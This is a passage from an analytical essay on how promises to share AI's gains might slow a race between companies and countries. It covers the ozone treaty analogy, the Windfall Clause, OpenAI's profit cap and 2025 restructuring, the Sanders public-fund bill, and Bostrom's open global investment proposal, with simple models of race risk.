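The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to trade restrictions. The treaty prohibited trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, so a country that stayed out could not simply take over the business that members gave up.

The threat of trade restrictions becomes stronger as more countries join. Suppose switching to substitutes costs a country 10, and being cut off from all its trading partners would cost it 20. The country should join once more than half of its trade is with members. If a fund pays 8 of the 10, the country should join once more than a tenth of its trade is with members. The fund therefore helps to bring countries in while there are still few members, and the trade restrictions make it costly for them to leave later.

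By mid-1990, treaty members accounted for over 90% of the world's production and use of these chemicals. China still imported about 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991, so the trade restrictions could have hurt it. Members also had a reason to enforce them, since banning imports protected their own companies from competitors that had not paid to switch.

However, trade restrictions do not seem to have been enough for China and India. In its cable of January 1988, the United States had already told its diplomats to mention the coming import ban, along with the ten-year delay, the availability of some substitutes and the danger to the atmosphere. Neither country joined until after the London conference added the fund and stronger promises on technology. The timing fits the view that the money mattered but doesn't prove it, because the import ban took effect only around the beginning of 1990 and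 the scientific evidence had become much stronger by then.

Substitutes were probably necessary for the treaty to work, because countries would have been far less willing to give up refrigeration than to change refrigerants. Substitutes also made the cost small enough for donors to cover. But China and India needed help only because switching still cost them money, so cheaper substitutes don't explain why they wanted a fund.

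Every country also shared the harm, although those at high latitudes had particular reason to worry. This helps explain why richer countries were willing to pay. It explains less well why poorer ones joined, because a country that stays out still benefits from the ozone that others protect. Climate change is a shared harm too, and countries have made much less progress on it, though replacing fossil fuels is a far larger job than replacing CFCs.

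Most likely, substitutes made a deal affordable, the fund persuaded the largest reluctant countries to accept it, and trade restrictions discouraged them from leaving. Nobody can measure these effects separately, because almost every country eventually faced all three.

Trade restrictions could enforce a promise to share AI's gains better than a fixed fine, because the value of trade may grow with the economy. But they would work only while the country breaking the promise still needed something from other countries, and a country with far better AI might not.

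### How refrigerants differ from weapons

No country expected to dominate others by making refrigerants, so relative gains hardly mattered. A government that restrained itself while a rival cheated lost some money but not its security. Members could tolerate taking five years to discover the illegal CFC-11. A state that secretly built much better AI for five years might be too strong to punish by the time anyone found out.

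The treaty's limits also gave some leading chemical companies a new market, because they could sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals. An AI company that slows down may have no equally valuable product to sell instead.

The amount needed was also small and fairly easy to estimate. Engineers can work out what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but nobody knows the incremental cost of giving up a lead in AI. In more than three decades, the fund has approved $4.5 billion for all 144 countries, less than half of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

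## OpenAI's profit cap and the Windfall Clause

The ozone fund paid developing countries years before they had to cut anything. An AI company that promises to share its future profits cannot pay them out in advance, because it has not earned them yet. One such promise is the Windfall Clause, a contract that Oxford researchers proposed but no major AI company appears to have signed. Another is the cap that OpenAI put on its investors' returns in 2019 and replaced with ordinary shares in 2025.

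### How the Windfall Clause would work

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. They measure profits against world output, so that inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger big payments, and they treat a yearly profit above 1% of world output as a windfall. Their illustrative rates rise in steps, like those of an income tax:

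| Yearly profit as a share of world output | The same band if world output is $120 trillion | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. They found no company in history that had earned enough to reach the 20% band.

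The payments depend on profit, so a company that spends everything it earns on its next model owes nothing, however powerful it becomes. OpenAI, for example, would owe nothing because it was still making large losses in late 2026.

### Why signing early is cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to be willing to sign while nobody knows who will win. If a company in 2019 saw a 1% chance of making that $5 trillion profit every year from 2060 onwards, they estimate that signing would have an expected cost of $649 million, using a discount rate of 10%. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. In return, the company could hope for goodwill from customers, easier recruitment and milder treatment by governments, starting on the day it signed.

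Delay therefore makes the promise easier to give, since an impatient company gets goodwill now and heavily discounts a payment due in 2060. But everyone else has to wait until 2060 too, so the same discounting makes the promise worth little to a rival deciding today whether to hold back.

The expected cost rises steeply as a windfall comes closer, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues warn that "the clock is ticking". By the same method, a company with a 20% chance of earning those profits starting in ten years would face an expected cost of about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much.

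Signing late might also be harder to defend in court. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, argues that American law judges a corporate donation by what directors could expect when they approved it. It compares the clause with stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

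OpenAI helped fund the Oxford research, and the report listed an OpenAI contact address for O'Keefe. If signing costs as little as the estimate suggests, the lack of signatures may mean that companies think a windfall is much more likely than 1%, or that they expect little goodwill from promising to share one. A critic in the forum discussion *FHI Report* objects that a company could sign cheaply and later have much less incentive to innovate, which would be an advantage for anyone who wants a slower race.

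Enforcement is a harder problem. The contract could cover subsidiaries to stop a company from hiding profits in them. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, warns that a court might not order a company to carry out the contract, and suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash. Google did something similar when it first sold shares in 2004, promising about 1% of its equity and profits to charity. It followed through the next year, whereas a windfall promise could go untested for decades.

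### Whether the clause would make a race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which companies cut safety in order to win and do so less when losing is more tolerable. If the winner donates a share τ of its prize, the companies behave as if their enmity *e* had fallen to

*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

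where *d* measures how little they care about the causes that receive the money. It is 0 if a donated dollar is worth as much to a company as a dollar of its own winnings, and 1 if the donation is worth nothing to it.

If two companies know each other's capabilities and losing is as bad for them as a disaster, their race ends in disaster 67% of the time without a clause. If the winner donates half of the prize and *d* is 0.2, the figure falls to 45% and each company's expected payoff roughly doubles, so both should want to sign.

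At the rate in the $5 trillion example, where the company gives away about 10%, the risk falls only to 64%. Under the illustrative brackets, a company would have to earn half of world output before it gave away even 44% of its profit. If the companies don't care about the causes at all, the clause has no effect on safety, however high the rate, because it gives the loser nothing it values. A clause designed to slow a race would therefore need much higher rates, and would work better if some of the money went to things that rival companies or governments wanted.

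Bova and colleagues are more optimistic than O'Keefe and colleagues that companies will sign late. In their model, companies often still want to join once they know who is ahead, because the leader also fears a disaster. They suggest that the clause should take effect only when every competitor has signed, so that signing first puts nobody at a disadvantage. But a single company could then block the clause by staying out. Everyone also has to believe that the winner will pay, but a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

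### What OpenAI promised in 2018 and 2019

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that would apply during the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

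If a rival believed that OpenAI would help it rather than overtake it, it could slow down near the end of the race. But the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is safe enough or close enough to building AGI. In a tight race, OpenAI could also reasonably claim to be ahead. Kokotajlo's forecast of a better-than-even chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 has about the same time horizon as the Charter's trigger, but it covers the whole industry rather than a single project.

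A year later, OpenAI (2019) created a company under the control of its nonprofit and limited what investors and employees could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, it negotiated those caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in single digits.

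OpenAI also expected, if successful, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. On that forecast, nearly all the wealth would have gone to the nonprofit. But the announcement said OpenAI might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

OpenAI presented the cap as a restraint as well as a way of sharing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said that the cap removed its incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap removes the reward for growth only after investors have reached it. An investor who has put in $10 billion with a cap of ten times still wants the company to race until that stake is worth $100 billion. The timing gap therefore applies here too, since most of the cap's effect on incentives would have come after OpenAI was already enormously valuable.

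### How the cap became a stake

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26% of it, worth roughly $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). The foundation also got the right to more shares if OpenAI's value reached a certain level. The Decoder reports that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of profits. In the restructuring, Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion.

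By the end of 2025, the foundation's holdings had grown to $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. In November 2026, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reported a much higher value for the company. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though new investors have probably reduced the foundation's percentage.

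Very little of this has reached the public. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of what the foundation owned at the end of 2025.

### What the public could expect under each arrangement

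Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly what the nonprofit would have received under the caps, because the later ones were private. The table uses two assumed limits on what investors and employees could together have received, $0.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Its figures are based on OpenAI paying out its entire value at once.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part if others could receive up to $0.5 trillion | Nonprofit's part if others could receive up to $2 trillion | Foundation's 26% stake |
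|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.25 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $0 | $0.33 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is worth more to the public if OpenAI is moderately successful, and the cap is worth far more if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. They are worth the same when the company's value is about 1.35 times the total that others could receive, which is $0.7 trillion in the first case and $2.7 trillion in the second.

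The old claim could still have had value in 2025 despite the zeros, because the company might have grown. Suppose OpenAI was worth $0.5 trillion because it had a 4% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and would otherwise be worth $0.1 trillion. With others limited to a total of $2 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would have been worth about $320 billion on average, compared with $130 billion for the stake. If OpenAI instead had even chances of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, the claim would have been worth nothing and the stake still $130 billion. Whether the public got a good deal therefore depends on how likely abundance was, and OpenAI's own 2019 forecast was a reason to keep the cap.

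### Why OpenAI changed the promise

Critics think OpenAI changed its promise as large profits became more likely. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, and later share issues did not dilute their stakes, they would have reached their cap of 100 times their investment when it was worth $300 billion. By the time of the restructuring, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. The Economist had already reported in 2023 that a rule change would make the cap rise. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also eventually dropped the word "safely" from its stated mission.

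OpenAI says the old structure prevented it from raising the capital it needed. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on capital. A cap is especially unattractive to investors when most of a company's value lies in a small chance of huge success. Suppose an investor puts in $10 billion, with a 10% chance of a fifty-fold return and a 90% chance of losing everything. The expected return is $50 billion without a cap, but if returns are capped at five times the investment, it falls to $5 billion, half of what the investor put in.

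OpenAI also says that the foundation's stake is worth a great deal and can provide money sooner. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". It plans to start by spending $25 billion on health and protection against the risks of AI, although the announcement gives no deadline. Under the cap, the foundation might have waited many years for its first large payment. Now it can sell shares or borrow against them while AI companies are still competing, if the terms of its holding allow it.

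Both accounts seem largely right. The nonprofit exchanged most of its claim on an enormous success for earlier, more certain money, a sensible trade for a charity that wants to act now. But the exchange gave investors most of the gains from abundance, which were the gains the original promise covered. The cap cost investors almost nothing while OpenAI was small. At a value of $10 trillion, removing it would be worth $5.4 trillion to them even if their combined limit had been $2 trillion. As extreme wealth becomes more likely, those who would have to pay under a promise to share it have more reason to renegotiate, and here they succeeded before the wealth arrived.

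### What the attorneys general required

The public did have someone to negotiate for it. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI had first proposed that the nonprofit should no longer oversee the business, and changed the plan after Delaware and California objected. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the main conditions:

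- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow.
- Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other foundation director must have no seat on the company's board.

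OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. Neither state brought back the cap or required the foundation to give away a minimum amount each year. Delaware hired a financial adviser, and California relied on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit, but neither document gives a value for the claim the nonprofit gave up.

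These conditions make the foundation's control more credible than the cap was, because OpenAI can't quietly remove it. It is less clear whether the foundation will use that control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who removed him left.

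### Whether any rival slowed down

The status of OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has been unclear since the restructuring. Delaware required the company to use the Charter's principles, and California required it to publish the Charter. But in April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* that do not include the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, three weeks after OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the guide to its work. OpenAI does not have to give California notice before changing the Charter.

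No competitor appears to have slowed down because of the Charter or the cap. OpenAI's own staff were best placed to judge the promises, and several of them, including Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021, while both were in force. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models. Anthropic's founders might have left over other disagreements and still believed the promises, but they evidently did not think the promises made a competitor unnecessary.

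The cap also gave rivals little reason to hold back. Profits above it would have gone to a nonprofit whose board included OpenAI's leaders, so Google's shareholders could expect nothing directly from OpenAI's success.

Events in September 2026 suggest that AI companies still had limited trust in one another. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. But a separate plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Mutual testing would have been a much smaller sacrifice for each company than giving up the race to help the other.

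Competition law is another obstacle. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month, alleging, on the basis of the companies' public statements, that they had agreed to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). If public support for a slower pace can lead to a lawsuit, a company would probably need the government's permission before agreeing to stop competing with a rival and start helping it.

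## Public shares in AI companies

Several proposals would give citizens shares in AI companies, like those OpenAI's nonprofit now holds, or sell such shares to foreign investors, including rival governments. Shares can let their owners benefit from future abundance sooner, because the price can rise this year if investors start to expect larger profits in 2040, and an owner who needs the money can sell. Shares also require less trust than a promised gift, since shareholders have a legal claim on whatever the company pays out.

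### Two American proposals

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half of each large AI company into a public fund. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had already offered in 2025 to give the Trump administration part of his company, according to Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake*. In April 2026 an OpenAI policy paper described a "Public Wealth Fund". SiliconANGLE reports that the fund would invest in leading AI developers and in businesses that use AI. It could pay the returns to American households. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) cites industry estimates that companies might donate between 1% and 5% of their shares.

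| | Sanders's bill | Donated stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Public's share of each company | 50% | Perhaps 1% to 5% |
| How the public gets it | A compulsory tax, paid in new shares | A voluntary gift |
| Who would hold the shares | A federal fund run by seven commissioners | Undecided: a national fund or children's investment accounts |
| When payments would start | Once Congress votes for them | Undecided |
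| Progress by late 2026 | In a Senate committee, with one sponsor | Early talks, with no agreement announced |

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, covers companies with yearly sales above $200 million from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund without payment, which would halve every existing owner's percentage of the company. Companies that also do other business would first have to split off their AI operations.

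*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that a 5% yearly payout would give every American more than $1,000. If the same companies donated 5% of their shares instead, the same payout rate would give each person about $100. The companies would owe the shares 90 days after the bill became law. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5%, so nobody would receive anything until Congress voted for it. Congress could spend the money on health care or housing instead of direct payments.

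The fund might struggle to find cash for payouts. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and companies that lose money, like OpenAI, have no profits to distribute. The fund could sell shares, but then the public would own less of any later abundance.

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of 1,690 American adults supported half-ownership in a Verasight survey, though the wording of the question may have raised the figure. But BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on Sanders's bill since it was referred to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

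The talks about donated stakes were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give up similar stakes, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported a few days later that Anthropic had not discussed one. Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a national fund, while Bessent preferred Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children (Fortune, 2026).

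Trump Accounts would bring back much of the delay. Children can't withdraw the money before the year they turn 18, so a child born in 2026 would wait until 2044. Families could watch the balance grow before then, which may win some political support. The accounts can hold only funds that track the whole American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025), so AI companies would make up only part of what each child owned.

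### How owning part of a rival changes a race

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 1, and each owns a fraction *s* of whatever the other wins. The winner keeps 1 − *s* and the loser gets *s*, so winning is worth 1 − 2*s* more than losing. The last column of the table uses these payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which two teams know each other's capabilities and a disaster leaves both with nothing.

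| Share each rival holds in the other's prize | Winner's result | Loser's result | Gap | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% |

Small stakes do little to reduce competition between rivals. If rivals own 10% of each other, their incentive to win falls by only a fifth, and so does their effort in the standard contest model. Stakes of 40% would cut effort by four-fifths, but a company is unlikely to give a competitor that much of itself voluntarily, especially if it expects to win.

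These results assume that a rival values every unit of the prize equally. With log utility, even a small stake matters a great deal to a rival that would otherwise get nothing. But a 10% stake only produces the 90/10 division used in most of the earlier examples, where racing was often still attractive.

Unlike a cross-holding, a public fund would not give the companies shares in each other. Suppose the fund took half of each of two rival companies and never used its votes. The remaining owners would receive half as much from winning but also bear half the cost of racing, so their best speed would stay the same.

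The Sanders bill could still slow companies down, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If it sold shares to pay for a $10 billion training run, private investors would provide all of the money and receive half of the return, so the run would have to be worth more than $20 billion for the existing private owners to gain. A company could avoid this by borrowing, since the fund would in effect bear half of the repayments, but borrowing is harder for a company that makes large losses.

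### What a public fund could do with its votes

A fund that owned half of every American AI company would have no financial reason to prefer that one of them win over another. In Gan's model, someone who controlled all three labs and wanted the highest total payoff would choose the much safer coordinated pace. Public ownership could therefore, in principle, get the companies to adopt a safer pace, which they say they cannot do alone.

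Sanders wants the fund to have this power, and said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". His bill lets the fund's representatives on company boards put public safety ahead of profit, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. But it also forbids the commissioners from using their votes in any way that coordinates competing companies' conduct, or has that effect. They could vote to slow down one company, but its rivals would then overtake it. If they voted for the same speed limit at every company, someone would probably challenge them in court. An exception for safety measures would solve this problem.

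The commissioners might also not want to slow AI down. At a 5% payout, a slowdown that cut the fund's value by a fifth would cost a family of four about $800 a year. American voters have tended to reward politicians much more for direct payments than for preventing disasters, so politicians could face pressure to protect the payments.

Even small stakes could influence the government. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. The same government might have to decide whether to block the release of one of the company's models. In The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms for the US*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warns that a government with such stakes would focus on making its investment pay. Zuckerman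 suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want public shareholders partly as insurance against regulation.

An American fund would not narrow the gap with China, because Chinese citizens would still get nothing from an American victory. Americans would have more to lose from a Chinese victory, which could reduce the value of their shares and their yearly payments. The fund might therefore calm the race between American companies, if it used its votes, while strengthening the argument for racing against China.

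### Whether shared owners soften competition

Large asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard already own shares in many companies that compete with each other. An investor with equal stakes in two airlines gains little when one cuts fares to take passengers from the other, and might prefer both to keep fares high. Economists have tested whether companies with the same owners compete less.

In the best-known study, published in 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared American air routes over time. Fares rose more on routes where the competing airlines gained more owners in common. They estimated that shared ownership raised fares by about 3% to 7% on the average route. They again found higher fares when they examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, which combined the two firms' airline holdings for reasons unrelated to any particular route.

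Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. They found that the link with fares came from each airline's share of passengers on a route, which is part of the earlier study's measure of shared ownership, rather than from who owned the airlines. Those shares can change along with fares for many reasons unrelated to ownership. The earlier result also depended on assumptions about who controls an airline during bankruptcy. A 2021 study of breakfast cereals by Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies looking after their shareholders' other investments.

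Ordinary shared ownership probably softens competition slightly, if at all. Even the higher estimate for airlines is a modest change in price, far smaller than the reduction in speed that would make Gan's labs safe. One likely reason is that index funds rarely tell managers what to do, and a chief executive's pay usually depends mostly on one company. A public fund that appointed directors could have more influence, but the airline studies can't show how much.

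Shared ownership may also affect research differently from prices. Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed in a 2019 model that companies with shared owners can invest more in research if their discoveries also help competitors, because the owners benefit from the competitors' gains too. AI companies learn a lot from one another, so shared owners might encourage them to pool ideas and advance faster. But the same owners would also suffer if one company's accident harmed the others, which is a reason to go slower. The effect on speed would depend on whether the owners worried more about missing discoveries or about such accidents.

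Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, already has a large holding of this kind. It received 27% of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring. A one-way stake of *s* shrinks the gap by *s* for both rivals, so this one should reduce each company's reason to beat the other by about a quarter. They have kept competing, though perhaps less fiercely than they would have without it.

### Selling shares to rival countries

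A proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom would address the gap between countries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The American government would encourage even its strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them.

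In one version, everyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with ten or a thousand votes would go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Some of the thousand-vote shares would be reserved for founders and other key parties. A government could invest without joining the framework, but it would have to join to get much influence.

If Chinese investors owned 20% of the leading American company and Americans owned none of its Chinese rival, the gap would fall from 1 to 0.8 for both countries. Matching stakes of 20% would reduce it to 0.6. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 20% of OpenAI would cost about $250 billion, which China's government could afford. Since China would pay the market price, the United States would not have to give anything away. However, buying newly issued shares would fund the race, so a reader of Bostrom's paper suggests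 that governments buy only from existing shareholders.

Bostrom argues for shares partly because of timing. If AI eventually produces astronomical wealth, a tiny fraction of it could satisfy almost everyone, and taxes or charity might provide that fraction without any shares. But Bostrom points out that this prospect may seem too unrealistic to comfort anyone in the years before superintelligence. A shareholding is easier to understand and can rise in value during those years, so it gives rivals something to lose while the race is still under way.

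Open investment would also spread ownership more widely than a national project. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Worldwide, it would be about 0.96 if all Americans had equal shares and nobody else had any, as with a fund that paid only Americans. For stock ownership today, it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and most of the world's poor would own almost nothing under either.

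### Why a rival might still race

A foreign shareholder has to trust the American government not to take the shares. Bostrom thinks property rights offer better protection than a treaty, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law, while the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. Foreign owners can sue in American courts. But he acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during national security crises. Chinese officials would probably think of 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine.

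The Sanders bill shows how a government might take much of the value of investors' shares without seizing them by force. A foreign investor with 20% of an American AI company would have 10% after the tax and receive no compensation. Bostrom's proposal depends on ruling out measures like this, yet more than two-thirds of Americans in the Verasight survey supported the tax. Citizens and foreign investors would compete for the same future profits.

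Shares do less to calm a race if the winner might confiscate them. If each side thinks there is a probability *q* that the winner will honour the loser's shares, the expected gap is 1 − 2*qs*. With stakes of 40%, the gap is 0.2 if both sides are sure the shares will be honoured, but 0.6 if they think the chance is 50%. A 40% stake with a 50% chance of being honoured therefore calms the race only as much as a fully reliable 20% stake.

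Bostrom suggests several ways to make confiscation harder. Companies could keep data centres and copies of their models in other countries, and those countries could seize them if the United States broke its promise. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries regularly sent approval. It would take two-thirds of the countries acting together to shut the company down. The American military would be unlikely to accept this for a system it relied on. Wealthy Americans who owned the same shares might be a better protection, since they would oppose confiscation for their own sake.

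Even a perfectly safe investment would not give a rival control of the technology or protection from attack. China could own 20% of an American company and still be unable to stop the United States from using the company's AI for weapons or banning exports of its best models. Bostrom expects that a rival such as China might therefore run its own AGI project even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect that ownership. He thinks the investment might reduce the urgency or scale of that project, and could persuade a rival to step back from the race if racing clearly carried an extreme risk for everyone.

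The rights attached to the shares could also become unenforceable if AI gave one government overwhelming power. A court judgment is of little use against a state that no longer needs foreign trade or the consent of its own investors, and whoever controlled the AI could decide who received its products. Investors might see this coming and sell, but the price would fall as soon as many of them tried. A government that had slowed its own AI programme because it owned shares would then have lost both the investment and the years in which it could have caught up.

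## Whether gains that arrive gradually ease rivalry

Company shares let people profit early from abundance that may come much later, but AI also produces benefits that people can use now. These immediate benefits suggest a hopeful reply to the timing objection. If AI makes both rivals somewhat richer every year, each can see during the race whether the other shares the gains. Each also builds up incomes and industries that a conflict would put at risk.

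The reply fits a common view of the competition. *2028*, Anthropic's (2026) policy paper on the United States and China, says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, competition and gains will overlap for years, and the timing gap is less clear-cut than the objection assumes.

Gradual gains weaken Drexler's argument, however, because people judge further gains against what they already have. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he writes that decision-makers must face "in effect a single-step decision" about a large expansion. Someone who earns $100,000 a year may care little in advance about doubling a huge windfall. But if that person's income grows gradually to $100 million, doubling it will then look as attractive as doubling $100,000 does today.

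### Seventeen small temptations

A thousandfold expansion equals about 17 successive expansions of 50%. With the same log utility as before, a grab is worthwhile at every step if its risk of failing is below 59%, whereas the risk would have to be below 8% if the whole expansion came at once.

This assumes that a side whose grab fails loses only the growth from that step. It could lose more, because the other side might refuse all further cooperation or start a war. The table shows the highest risk of failure at which a grab is still worth attempting under three assumptions.

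| 50% steps already taken | Each side's wealth (start = 1) | Failure costs only this step's growth | Failure costs all growth still to come | Failure also wipes out earlier gains, but the actor looks only one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59% | 8% | 59% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 59% | 11% | 19% |
| 10 | 58 | 59% | 17% | 12% |
| 16 | 657 | 59% | 59% | 8% |

A patient actor that would lose all later growth is cautious at first, as in Drexler's model, but becomes more tempted as the remaining growth shrinks. An actor that looks only one step ahead is very tempted at first and becomes more cautious as it gets richer, provided a failed grab would destroy what it already has.

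The last column gives the hopeful reply some support, because the protection it shows requires neither patience nor faith in forecasts. But this protection is weakest before anyone has gained much, and the world is still near that point. At the typical growth rate Drexler gives, world output rises about 11% in three years. Even if AI had caused all the growth since 2023, the gain would be only about a quarter of the first step.

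### Why a shared gain can still worry a rival

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in the 1980s that a state may reject a deal that makes both sides richer if its rival would gain more, because the rival could later use the extra gain against it. Scholars call this a concern for relative gains.

States can reason this way even if they care only about their own gains. Powell modelled such states in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, cooperation breaks down when the expected losses from fighting are small enough for force to be a real option, because a state can use a larger share today to gain an advantage over its rival tomorrow. The states can cooperate despite unequal gains if those losses would be too great for them to consider fighting.

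Suppose a sale of AI chips is worth $10 billion to the United States and $30 billion to China. If every dollar China gains forces the United States to spend another 20 cents on defence, the United States still gains $4 billion overall. If the figure is 50 cents, it loses $5 billion overall, even though the sale itself benefits both countries.

AI probably belongs towards the dangerous end of this range. Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power grows by itself, because more computing allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It also expects a government to be able to deploy a model's new military abilities "in weeks, not years". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the tighter chip controls it recommends, but Chinese officials seem to have similar worries. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports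 that the potential of models like Anthropic's Mythos to strengthen cyberattacks has alarmed Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

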